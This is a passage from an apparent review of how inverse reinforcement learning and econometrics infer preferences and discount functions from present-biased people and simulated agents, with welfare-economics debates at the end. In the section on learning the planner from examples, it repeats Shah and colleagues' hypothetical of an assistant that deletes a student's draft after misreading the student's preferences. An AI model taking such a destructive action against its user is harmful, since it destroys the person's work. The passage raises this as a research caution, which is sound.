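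A naive person expects their later self to apply δ but not β. The learner doesn't know δ, and in period 1 δ affects both how much the person values the later reward and how likely they think they are to earn it. In general, the data then give only a range of values for β and δ. Mahajan and colleagues can narrow the range to a single value for each by assuming that naive people have the same δ as everyone else, or by adding a technical condition that no data can test. If people foresee only part of their present bias, the data do not determine β, δ or the present bias that people expect of themselves. If δ is known, the other two can be worked out.

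Even when the data are sufficient in principle, the estimates can be very imprecise. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that for sophisticated agents, exclusion restrictions usually determine β and δ but make them hard to estimate, because the restrictions capture preference reversals poorly. Suppose that βδ is 0.5 and the learner wants to know whether δ is 0.95 or 0.83. If a promise in period 3 is worth 2 and the person would otherwise accept the offer 27 per cent of the time, the promise raises this to 49 per cent if δ is 0.95 and 46 per cent if δ is 0.83. The learner would need more than 1,000 observations for that gap to reach two standard errors, even if it knew everything else exactly. The posted text of the paper omits the results of its empirical application, so it does not show how serious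 the problem is in practice.

### Mammograms and bed nets

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied this kind of model to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, which is a nuisance now and may bring a large benefit later. They reported evidence of both present bias and naivety. They also gave a general proof that such models are "generically" identified. Abbring and Daljord criticized the proof in a published comment, arguing that under Fang and Wang's definition, a model could count as generically identified even if no data would determine its parameters. The comment removes a reason for trusting the mammography estimates, though it does not show that they are wrong.

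Mahajan and colleagues had richer data, from a trial in 47 villages in Odisha, India. A micro-lender offered its clients insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. A single net cost 173 rupees, while the median household expected a malaria episode in a working man to cost 2,330 rupees. Most households thought the nets gave very good protection, yet only about half of the 566 in the analysis bought one.

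The researchers had asked people how likely they were to catch malaria with a treated net, with an untreated net and with no net. These beliefs provided the exclusion restriction, since someone who trusts the nets more expects a larger future benefit but pays the same price today. The researchers also asked people to choose between sums of money at different dates. A quarter of the households showed at least one pattern of impatience that suggested hyperbolic discounting, which the researchers treated in their model as an imperfect sign of time inconsistency.

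Mahajan and colleagues estimated that 36 per cent of households were time-consistent, 48 per cent naive and 16 per cent sophisticated. The shared δ was 0.999 per six months, implying almost no ordinary impatience. The estimates of β were 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones, far below those in other studies they cite, which found a β of 0.83 to 0.90 for effort in laboratory experiments, 0.55 for going to the gym and 0.40 for job search among low-paid American workers.

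The estimates also depend heavily on the assumptions. When Mahajan and colleagues assumed that every household was time-consistent, they estimated a δ of 0.01 from the same purchases, as if people cared about almost nothing six months away. This is a real-data example of the error an exponential learner makes when its discount rate is free. When they assumed that only households without a preference reversal were time-consistent, they estimated a δ of 0.08 and a β of almost 1.

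The split between naive and sophisticated households is particularly doubtful. To keep the number of parameters small, the model ties the three shares together with a formula from genetics, so an estimate of 36 per cent for the time-consistent share fixes the other two at 48 and 16 per cent. The answers about money were also supposed to help separate the types, but the estimated time-consistent share was nearly the same among households with a reversal (35 per cent) as among the rest (36 per cent). And when the researchers let time-consistent and time-inconsistent households have different values of δ, the order of the two present-bias estimates reversed, to 0.10 for naive households and 0.05 for sophisticated ones. Both versions show strong present bias, but it is hard to tell from the data which households were aware of it.

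### What commitment choices reveal

A sophisticated person may pay to restrict their own later choices, as the sophisticated agent at the gym would, which gives the learner evidence of time inconsistency before any plan fails. A naive agent expects to follow its plans, just as a time-consistent agent does, so neither would pay for such a restriction. The learner can detect the naive agent's present bias only by also observing what it does later.

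The bed-net trial also offered a commitment device. The nets needed fresh insecticide after six months and again after twelve, and each treatment cost 15 rupees for a single net. Households could pay for each treatment when it was due, or choose a contract that included both in the original loan. Households that chose the inclusive contract had 92 per cent of their nets treated after six months and 84 per cent after twelve, compared with 36 and 19 per cent for the ordinary contract. Mahajan and colleagues found slightly higher demand for the inclusive contract among naive households than among sophisticated ones, whom economists might expect it to attract, but the difference was negligible. Sophisticated households made up about 8 per cent of the buyers of the ordinary contract and about 9 per cent of the buyers of the inclusive one.

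The prices suggest an explanation. The inclusive contract for a single net cost 203 rupees, exactly the price of the net plus two treatments. A household that fully expected to pay for the treatments, whether naive or time-consistent, lost nothing by including them. The commitment cost nothing extra, so choosing it is weak evidence of sophistication.

Paying for a commitment contract is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that people understand how biased they are. Mahajan and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bai and colleagues (2021) on care to prevent hypertension in rural Punjab, where many people who chose commitment contracts then failed to comply with them. The estimated β was 0.365 on average, and the value people expected of themselves was more than twice as high. Refusing to pay is weaker evidence still, since the person may be naive, time-consistent, or sophisticated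 but worried about losing flexibility.

### Planners and rewards

All these methods assume that people pursue their rewards in a roughly sensible way and that the learner only needs to find out how they discount. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined the problem without that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner sees the complete policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, and has to recover the reward function and the planner from it.

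It cannot do this from behaviour alone, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function, there is a planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple pairs, which they call degenerate. Applied to the naive agent that buys a gym membership and goes home, they would be:

- **An indifferent planner with no rewards:** the agent wants nothing, and its planner simply buys a membership and goes home whatever the rewards are.
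- **A greedy planner with a reward for each observed action:** the agent enjoys buying memberships and enjoys going home, and it never looks beyond the present step.
- **An anti-greedy planner with the opposite rewards:** the agent dislikes both actions, and it always does what it dislikes most.

The behaviour also stays the same if the correct explanation is changed so that every reward has the opposite sign and the planner seeks the lowest total instead of the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and think her hand is better, or she may think her opponent's hand is better and want to flatter him by letting him win.

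Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is almost as simple as any explanation could be. The mirror image of the correct explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

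The correct explanation is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, such as that centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating people's goals from their errors. The result about the mirror image doesn't depend on this conjecture. Both parts of the argument assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is very short.

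### When the learner considers only a few discount functions

Limiting the learner to models of exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents avoids most of this problem. All of these agents try to get more reward, which rules out the indifferent planner, the anti-greedy planner and the mirror image. The learner therefore won't infer that someone who keeps missing the gym is trying to become unfit.

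The greedy planner is harder to exclude, because it is an exponential discounter with a γ of 0, or a hyperbolic discounter with an extremely large k. A learner with a free discount rate can always explain a person's behaviour by supposing that they enjoy whatever they do and care nothing about the future. Ruling out a γ of exactly 0 doesn't help much, because every other discount factor also fits with its own set of rewards, by Magnac and Thesmar's result. In this restricted setting, the learner is unlikely to reverse all of a person's preferences, but it can still badly misjudge how they weigh present downsides against later benefits.

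When the insurer's bonus made the agent exercise more often, the learner inferred that the agent cared about the next step. But a greedy planner could also exercise more often if the bonus made exercise itself more enjoyable. The behaviour alone does not rule this out, so the learner relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the bonus affects only later rewards. Similarly, Maya's reversal shows time inconsistency only if she did not lose interest in the concert.

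### What further assumptions cost

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few "normative assumptions", combined with enough data, will be enough to infer preferences. These are assumptions beyond simplicity, which they think people share because people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree. Shah and colleagues tried one candidate, the assumption that people's planning is close to noisy rationality. When someone is systematically far from rational, as a heavily addicted person may be, a learner that assumes this will attribute some of their irrationality to their preferences.

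Observing people in several environments can also help, provided that their rewards and their way of planning stay the same. One of the earlier gym examples altered the rewards by raising the reward for buying a membership from −1 to 11 and lowering the reward for whatever the agent did next by 24. The hyperbolic agent behaved identically with the original and altered rewards. If the gym opened only three steps after the purchase, the later loss would count for 24/4 = 6 at the time of buying. Buying a membership and then going home would be worth −1 with the original rewards and 5 with the altered ones, so a sophisticated agent would buy the membership only with the altered rewards. Skalse and Abate cite Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), who use several environments in this way for exponential discounters.

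Observing the person in new environments doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a degenerate planner can reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment at once. New environments help only after the learner has restricted the planners it will consider.

The learner could also ask people what they want. The smoker who says he wants to quit gives the learner information that his smoking does not, and the bed-net study relied on what people said about malaria. But speaking is also behaviour, and a learner needs some assumption about when people's statements reflect their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A naive person who says they will start going to the gym next month is sincere, and the learner should probably treat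 the statement as good evidence of what they want but poor evidence of what they will do.

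## Methods that model the discounting, and how they have performed

To infer someone's discounting along with their preferences, a learner has to rule out most of the possible explanations of their behavior in advance. Some researchers have done this by writing a time-inconsistent agent into the learner's model by hand. Others have supplied the rewards and inferred only the discount function, or trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. They have tested these methods mostly on simulated agents, because they know the preferences they programmed and can check the learner's answer against them.

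### A hyperbolic agent as a recursive program

In the simulations that Evans and colleagues use to value an action, a counter d records the number of steps between the present and the simulated moment. The expected utility of action a in state s at delay d is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here U is the reward function, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. When the agent really acts, it sets d to 0 and chooses with softmax noise.

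Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the counter they use to predict a′. The naive agent uses d + 1, while the sophisticated agent uses 0, the value it will use when it acts.

Evans and colleagues apply the model to someone walking through a small grid of streets to find a meal. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, one slightly closer to the start and the other on the shortest route to the café. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards.

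Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, while a café meal is worth −10 on arrival and 20 a step later. Without discounting, the donut's total value is 0 and the café meal's is 10. The table shows the discounted values for k = 1, with distances chosen for illustration.

| | Nearer donut branch | Donut branch on the short route | Café by the short route | Café by a longer route |
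|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Value at the start | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Value one step from the second donut branch | | 1.67 | 1.33 | |

The naive agent heads for the café by the short route, but one step from the donut shop's second branch, it finds the donut more attractive and goes in. The sophisticated agent foresees that the short route would end in a donut worth 0.33, so it takes the longer route, which avoids the shop.

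The naive agent's route suggests that its plans changed along the way, because an agent with stable plans would have little reason to take it. An agent that wanted a donut from the start could have gone to the nearer branch.

### Inferring preferences from a few meals

The learner has to infer the agent's utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its discount strength k, its noise level, and its type, which can be naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Evans and colleagues give each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range. The program then tries every combination on a grid of values and calculates how likely the observed route is under each one.

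From the naive agent's route, the learner infers that the agent is either naive or very noisy. If the agent is naive, it must value the café more than a donut, because it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the donut. With the numbers in the table, the later utility of the café meal would have to be between about 16 and 22. That range is fairly precise for a single walk, but it depends on knowing k and all the other utilities.

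The longer route is more ambiguous, because the agent may be avoiding temptation or may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Even if the learner knows that the agent is sophisticated, it can infer only how k and the value of the café relate, not either one alone. The café must be worth enough that the agent didn't go straight to the nearer donut branch, but not so much that it could have walked past the donuts without giving in.

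Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three episodes in which the same agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, with a reported margin of 0.05. The probability rises if the prior makes high noise less likely.

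This shows that a model of discounting can reverse the conclusion drawn from a simple count of choices. But 0.59 is close to even odds, and a different prior would change it. The candidate agents also include no exponential discounter, so the experiment did not test whether the learner could tell a steep exponential curve from a hyperbolic one.

### People's judgements of the same walks

Evans and colleagues had drawn the routes themselves, so they had no independent record of what the agent wanted. They used human judgement as the standard instead, reasoning that people are good at working out each other's preferences in familiar situations.

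In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive or the sophisticated route and rated four explanations of it on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. However, they had already watched two episodes suggesting that the agent preferred the café, and they knew that the agent was well informed. The experiment therefore shows that people find temptation a plausible explanation when they already know what someone prefers, but not that they can infer the preference.

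In the second experiment, people explained the routes in their own words, without these hints. Thirty-one people saw the naive route and 40 saw the sophisticated one. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because time inconsistency produces these routes only for a narrow range of utilities. Evans and colleagues report that the model's three leading explanations were the same as people's, but this was an easy test because the only remaining category was "other".

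In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and judged which restaurant the agent preferred. 54 per cent judged that it preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent margin of 7 percentage points, but with 50 people that is about one standard error, and the usual 95 per cent margin would be about 14 points. The data are consistent with an even split under either margin, but they count against the idea that nearly everyone takes the most frequent choice to be the preferred one.

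The similarity between 54 and 59 per cent supports the model less than it appears to, because the first figure is the share of people who gave a particular answer and the second is one learner's confidence in that answer. A group could split 54 to 46 even if everyone in it was certain. Human judges may also share the model's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues call for better measures.

### An impulsive system and a planning system

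Time inconsistency can also arise without a hyperbolic formula. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person as an impulsive system 1 and a planning system 2, each with its own reward function and exponential discount rate. System 2 can override system 1, but doing so incurs a penalty proportional to the reward that system 1 gives up.

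In Peysakhovich's example, a person chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. ψ is the penalty for overriding each unit of system 1's reward. If the snack is available now, the donut has a combined value of −1 and the kale has a value of 1 − ψ, so the person chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2.

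If the person will eat the snack one step later, both systems discount it. System 1 discounts more steeply, so it is easier to override, and the person chooses kale as long as ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of Systems 1 and 2. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, the limit is 3.3, compared with 2 when the person eats the snack immediately. Someone with a ψ of 3 would order kale for tomorrow but eat a donut today.

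The combination can look much like hyperbolic discounting, because the sum of the two systems' exponential curves falls steeply at first and slowly later. In one version of the model, the person acts to maximise system 2's value plus ψ times system 1's value. If ψ is 5 and both systems value some reward equally, the reward keeps about 67 per cent of its weight over the first step of delay and about 98 per cent between the tenth step and the eleventh.

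Peysakhovich placed this agent in a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie, setting ψ at 5. When the agent starts in a corner of the grid, it walks around the donut to reach the smoothie. When it starts close to the donut, it eats the donut. An ordinary IRL learner infers from this behavior that the agent likes donuts, because it cannot otherwise explain why the agent eats them when they are near. A designer who relied on this inference would offer the agent a donut rather than nothing, although system 2, whose rewards Peysakhovich treats as the person's true goals, values the donut at −1.

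The adapted learner computes how a two-system agent would plan under each candidate pair of reward functions, then selects the pair that makes the observed walks most likely. It correctly inferred that only system 1 valued donuts. But the learner was given both true discount rates, and the walks contained very little noise. The calculation was also slow, and search methods that made only local improvements gave poor answers.

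The adapted learner also had to assume either that system 1 plans as if system 2 will never override it (the naive version) or that it anticipates being overridden (the sophisticated version). A learner that assumed the sophisticated version still ranked the preferences of naive agents correctly. A learner that assumed the naive version misread sophisticated agents as badly as ordinary IRL did, so a small mistake about an agent's foresight can cancel the whole benefit of modelling its inconsistency.

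### Recovering the discount function when the rewards are known

A learner has an easier task if it already knows the rewards and needs to infer only the discounting. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, developed a method for this in continuous time. They treat the discount function as the probability that a reward will still be available after a delay of t, as in Sozou's explanation of hyperbolic discounting, and they use a more general hyperbola:

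d(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a

Setting a = 1 gives the usual hyperbola with k = 1/b. Schultheis and colleagues prove that when rewards continue forever, their total value is finite only if a is above 1, so they restrict their examples to that case. The hazard rate, or risk of losing the reward at each moment, is h(t) = a/(b + t), which falls over time.

To plan with this function, the agent has to keep track of the time as well as its state. The value V(x, t) of being in state x at time t satisfies

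h(t)·V(x, t) = max over actions [reward + change in V as time passes + expected change in V as the state changes]

The left side is the value the agent expects to lose to the risk at each moment, and the right side is what it expects to gain if it acts as well as possible. In a stable environment with exponential discounting, h is constant and the time term disappears. Schultheis and colleagues solve the general equation with a neural network. They pick random states and times, measure how far the network's values are from satisfying the equation, and adjust the network to reduce the gap.

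The learner infers the discount function from the moments when an agent switches from one action to another. At each switch, the two actions must be equally valuable to the agent. The learner therefore chooses the parameters a and b that make the two actions' values as close to equal as possible across all the recorded switches.

Schultheis and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks but not on people. In the first, an agent chooses between spending income for an immediate reward and investing it in a bank balance that pays interest. It spends at first and invests later. In the second, the agent moves along a line, collects a small reward nearby, waits, and eventually goes to a larger reward further away. They added noise to the agent's switching times and tested a range of values for a and b. The fit was best close to the true values, and the direction of improvement mostly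 pointed towards them.

They describe the agent's change of behaviour as a preference reversal, but the agent measures delay from the start of the task, so, like Sozou's agent, it keeps to its original plan, which was to invest once the risk had fallen. In a stable version of the same task, a naive hyperbolic agent would keep spending and keep planning to invest later. A learner that applied this method to the naive agent would fit the wrong kind of behaviour.

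Researchers have plenty of human data for the case where the rewards are known, because they set the sums of money themselves in standard experiments on delay. For instance, *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* fits a hyperbolic model with softmax noise to 24,277 choices between sooner and later offers. It estimates parameters for each person, using the whole group's data to stabilize them. It does not compare the hyperbola with other curves.

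*Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making* reports such a comparison for participants who had taken a placebo. Of four candidate curves, a hyperbola best described how rewards lost value with delay, and a parabola best described the loss with effort. A learner watching someone at a gym would therefore need to model delay and effort separately. Neither experiment tests whether a learner can discover what a person values, because the rewards were known.

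### Learning the planner from examples

All these methods require someone to choose the form of the bias. Shah and colleagues point out that a wrong choice can do harm. A learner that explained a student's late nights of writing by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoyed the nights themselves, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn the person's way of planning from data.

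Their learner contains a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. It is structured like value iteration, a standard method that finds good actions by repeatedly updating the value of each state. Once the network has learned to plan like the person, the learner keeps it fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network reproduces the person's behaviour.

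Learning both parts without any assumptions would run into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, so Shah and colleagues tested two. One version of the learner is given the person's rewards in 7,000 tasks, uses them to train the network, and then infers the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. The other assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts both the network and the rewards to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour. Both versions assume the person plans the same way in every task.

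The tasks were random mazes on a 14 by 14 grid, and the simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. After the learner had inferred the rewards, an optimal planner acted on them, and Shah and colleagues measured what percentage of the maximum possible true reward it earned. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives a range because the researchers trained that version in two ways.

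| Simulated person | Exact planner, assuming near-optimal behaviour | Network trained to assume noisy rationality | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98 | 74 | 87 | 86–89 |
| Naive | 96 | 74 | 91 | 85–88 |
| Sophisticated | 97 | 77 | 92 | 84–88 |
| Optimal with added noise | 9 | 91 | 91 | 88–91 |
| Naive with added noise | 48 | 77 | 99 | 76–83 |
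| Sophisticated with added noise | 48 | 75 | 99 | 77–80 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They base this on the optimal agent, for which the exact planner scored 98 per cent and the networks about 10 points less. An exact planner also beat every network on the hyperbolic agents without noise, scoring 96 or 97 per cent even though it ignored their bias.

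With noisy hyperbolic agents, the result reverses. The network trained with known rewards scored 99 per cent, while the exact planner scored 48. The exact planner did poorly mainly because it assumed too little noise. Discounting does not explain the poor result, because the planner scored only 9 per cent with a noisy agent that had no bias. The table contains no exact planner with a suitable noise level, so it can't show whether a learned planner would beat one.

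The network's success also depended on the known rewards. Without them, the learned planner did no better, or only a few points better, than one that assumed noisy rationality. But a designer who needs IRL usually doesn't have thousands of tasks in which the person's true rewards are known.

The test also made it easy to score well, because an agent in these mazes can earn most of the reward by finding the best square and staying there. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality worked so well because even a biased agent reveals the best square if it eventually reaches it. The preferences of a hyperbolic agent that keeps stopping at a smaller reward would be harder to infer. Shah and colleagues also expected their method to improve as neural planners improved, so the network's disadvantage may have shrunk since 2019.

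The same experiments show that choosing the method that best predicts behaviour can mean choosing almost worthless rewards. One version of the learner trained the network and the rewards together without first learning to imitate an optimal agent. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, it predicted 71 per cent of the naive agent's actions correctly, the best result of any method, but planning with the rewards it had inferred earned only about 3 per cent of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25 per cent of the actions, but planning with its inferred rewards earned 96 per cent. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because several actions are often equally good in these mazes.

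### What a correct model gains and a wrong one loses

A learner can sometimes infer more about the preferences of someone with a known bias than about those of someone with none. Suppose the learner knows that the agent at the gym is naive and noise-free, with k = 1. If the agent buys a membership and then goes home, the learner can infer from the purchase that the benefit of exercise is at least 27, and from the going home that it is at most 32. If an exponential agent with a γ of 0.9 buys a membership and then exercises, the learner can infer only that the benefit is at least 19.

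Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this effect across eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including softmax noise, excessive optimism and hyperbolic discounting. They created 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and simulated agents with different amounts of each bias. They then measured how much probability a learner that knew the exact bias gave to the true reward function after observing up to 30 steps of behaviour.

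With enough data, the learner did better with a biased agent than with a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses. It did better because a biased agent behaves differently under reward functions that may all produce the same behavior in a rational agent. A bias isn't helpful in itself, since extreme amounts often made inference worse.

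Their hyperbolic agent differs from the ones in the restaurant grid, though. It updates the value of a state with the formula (r + V)/(1 + kV), where V is the value of the next state. A single reward r that is t steps away is then worth r/(1 + krt), so the agent discounts larger rewards more steeply. Each extra step of delay adds k to the reciprocal of a payment's value, whatever the payment's size, so two payments keep the same order as they approach. The agent therefore doesn't reverse its choice between 100 dollars and 110 dollars a day later. This means the experiment tests a hyperbolic curve without the broken plans that make hyperbolic discounting a problem for IRL.

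Chan and colleagues also tested a driving task with simulated drivers that looked a fixed, small number of steps ahead rather than discounting hyperbolically. With a three-step horizon, a driver whose reward function gave speed a high weight went off the road to overtake, while one that gave it less weight merged into the next lane. Drivers with a seven-step horizon behaved in much the same way whatever their reward function. Out of four possible reward functions, the learner typically gave the true one a probability of about one half for the three-step drivers. For the seven-step drivers the probability was about one quarter, no better than a guess.

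Chan and colleagues found that using the wrong model of a bias affected inference much more than the bias itself did. A learner that assumed softmax noise when agents had other biases sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than the softmax learner. This is encouraging for designers who know that people are present-biased but cannot measure k precisely, but it doesn't help them if they are wrong about whether people are naive, as Peysakhovich's mixed results show.

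In *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Zatezalo (2023) tested ordinary IRL more directly on hyperbolic agents. Zatezalo applied a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, which did not account for the agents' discounting, to simulated agents on a 6 by 6 grid with a small, a medium and a large reward. The thesis measured how closely the paths produced by the inferred rewards matched those of an unbiased agent. The similarity was at most 43 per cent for sophisticated agents and 39 per cent for naive ones, and it was lower when the agents discounted more steeply.

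These figures are weak evidence. Exponential agents produced similar ones, between about 21 and 45 per cent depending on γ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hyperbolic discounting. Zatezalo also doubts that the naive and sophisticated agents worked as intended. The printed formula gives each agent the most favourable delay. For a positive reward, that delay would be zero, which would remove the discounting.

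### What the methods assume, and the lack of tests on people

Each method replaces the assumption of exponential discounting with other assumptions, some of which are just as hard to justify for a real person.

| Method | What the learner must be given | What it infers | What the researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | A hyperbolic formula, three possible agent types and limited ranges for the unknowns | Utilities, beliefs, k, agent type and noise | Invented routes, compared with people's judgements |
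| Peysakhovich | Both true discount rates and the way system 1 predicts the future | The rewards of both systems | Simulated agents |
| Schultheis and colleagues | The true rewards, a model of the environment and a general hyperbola | Two parameters of the discount function | Simulated agents |
| Shah and colleagues | Either many tasks with known rewards or near-optimal behaviour | The way of planning and the remaining rewards | Simulated agents |
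| Chan and colleagues | The kind of bias and, for the best results, its strength | The reward function | Simulated agents |

Only Evans and colleagues infer the strength of hyperbolic discounting and the preferences together without any examples of known rewards. This works because their world is tiny and their priors are narrow. In larger problems the data may be too weak for this, and Abbring and colleagues found present bias hard to estimate even with restrictions designed for the purpose. The study of bed nets in Odisha attempted the same joint inference on real households, but its results depended heavily on its assumptions.

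Chan and colleagues say they did not use human subjects because an experimenter can't assign someone a bias, people usually have several biases at once, and the experimenter doesn't know the person's true reward function. Testing a method against people's own reports of what they want could make an inaccurate method appear to succeed if those reports reflect the biases under study.

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by testing predictions, as Kim and colleagues did with their road-crossing and driving tasks. A more useful test of a discounting model would involve choices for which the competing explanations lead to different predictions, such as whether someone accepts a binding gym booking for next month.

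Such a test would have to last for weeks, and people may change in that time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human error, including by Evans and colleagues, assumes a fixed policy. Someone who has wasted two gym memberships may learn to expect the same again and refuse a third. A learner that treats naivety as permanent could easily conclude that this person had lost interest in getting fit.

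## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should be learned

When a learner put the benefit of exercise at 16.7, it was wrong because the simulated agent's reward function contained the number 30. Real people have no such number written down anywhere. To say that a learner has misread someone who keeps skipping the gym, a researcher needs an argument about what that person really prefers. The usual argument goes like this:

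1. The person has a stable reward function, which does not change as the day of the exercise approaches.
2. Hyperbolic discounting distorts the way the person pursues those rewards.
3. So a learner should recover the reward function, and a system that acts for the person should set the discounting aside.

The argument suits designers because it turns a conflict between what someone plans on Sunday and what they want on Thursday into an estimation problem. But both of its premises are open to doubt. Economists have examined them closely, usually while asking how a government should judge the welfare of people who break their own plans.

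### Whether a stable reward function lies beneath the behaviour

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have such stable preferences. They criticise what they call preference purification, a common procedure in behavioural economics. Economists treat departures from rational choice as mistakes, then reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this procedure implausibly assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological exterior.

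An IRL system with a hyperbolic model fits this description closely. It divides the person at the gym into a set of rewards and a discount curve that interferes with pursuing them. In a simulation, both parts exist because someone programmed them. A real person who looks forward to exercise on Sunday and dreads it on Thursday may feel differently on different days and have no settled value for it. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, since very different reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well.

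Thoma (2020), discussing a later book by Sugden, calls this critique powerful. Welfare economists want to avoid paternalism, so they judge people's lives by those people's own preferences. If no single preference lies behind a person's inconsistent choices, an economist who overrides one of those choices can't claim to be doing what the person really wanted.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without the inner agent. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be the result of making a person's attitudes coherent, even if no inner agent already holds it. This answers the psychological objection well. But coherence does not settle which preference to learn, because the person at the gym would be coherent if they exercised every time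 and equally coherent if they never joined.

### The long-run view

Even if the person has stable rewards, calling their discounting a distortion requires a standpoint from which to judge it. Rabin and O'Donoghue imagine a period before the first decision, in which the person gives every later period equal weight. They call this the long-run perspective and describe it as what a fully informed person would wish for their own future behaviour.

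One of their examples shows the appeal of this view. A person must miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and the report brings the same later reward whichever Saturday the person writes it. β is 0.5, and there is no other discounting. On the first Saturday, a naive person values next week's film at only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is less than 3, so they put off the report. The same thing happens on the next two Saturdays, and the person misses the film worth 13. They would have rejected that outcome on the first Saturday, when they valued the last film at 6.5 and the first at 3.

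A mild bias can also do great harm. Suppose β is 0.9 and the effort a task requires grows by 10 per cent a week. Doing the task next week always seems to require 1 per cent less effort than doing it now, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 20 weeks of delay, the task requires 6.7 times as much effort as it did at the start.

A more cautious standard counts one outcome as better only if the person prefers it at every stage. Rabin and O'Donoghue consider this too strong. On the first Saturday, the person prefers to write the report a week later, by a margin of 0.5, but on the second Saturday they would prefer to have written it already, by a margin of 5. Neither outcome counts as better under this standard, even though the margin in favour of writing the report on the first Saturday is ten times as large.

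The long-run view is harder to define for a true hyperbola because it has no separate part to remove, whereas with quasi-hyperbolic discounting one can remove β and keep δ. The further ahead a hyperbolic agent plans, the more nearly equal its weights on any two dates become, so the long-run standpoint would involve no discounting. A reward of 101 in ten years would then be better than 100 today. For almost any value of k, a hyperbolic discounter would agree with that ranking only when planning about 1,000 years in advance. It is hard to see why such a distant standpoint should decide what is good for the person now.

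### Counting only the choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to assess welfare without relying on hidden rewards or a privileged standpoint. They take a person's choices as a guide to welfare simply because they are that person's choices, and treat utility functions as tools for predicting those choices. On their criterion, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes picks x and sometimes y when both are available, the criterion doesn't rank them.

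Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who chooses y a day in advance and x when the moment comes. One could trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, or the later one on the grounds that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that patterns of choice can't show which choice to respect, and that asking the person doesn't help. The person has to answer before the moment arrives, so the answer is another choice made in advance, and relying on it assumes that such choices should be trusted, which is the point in dispute.

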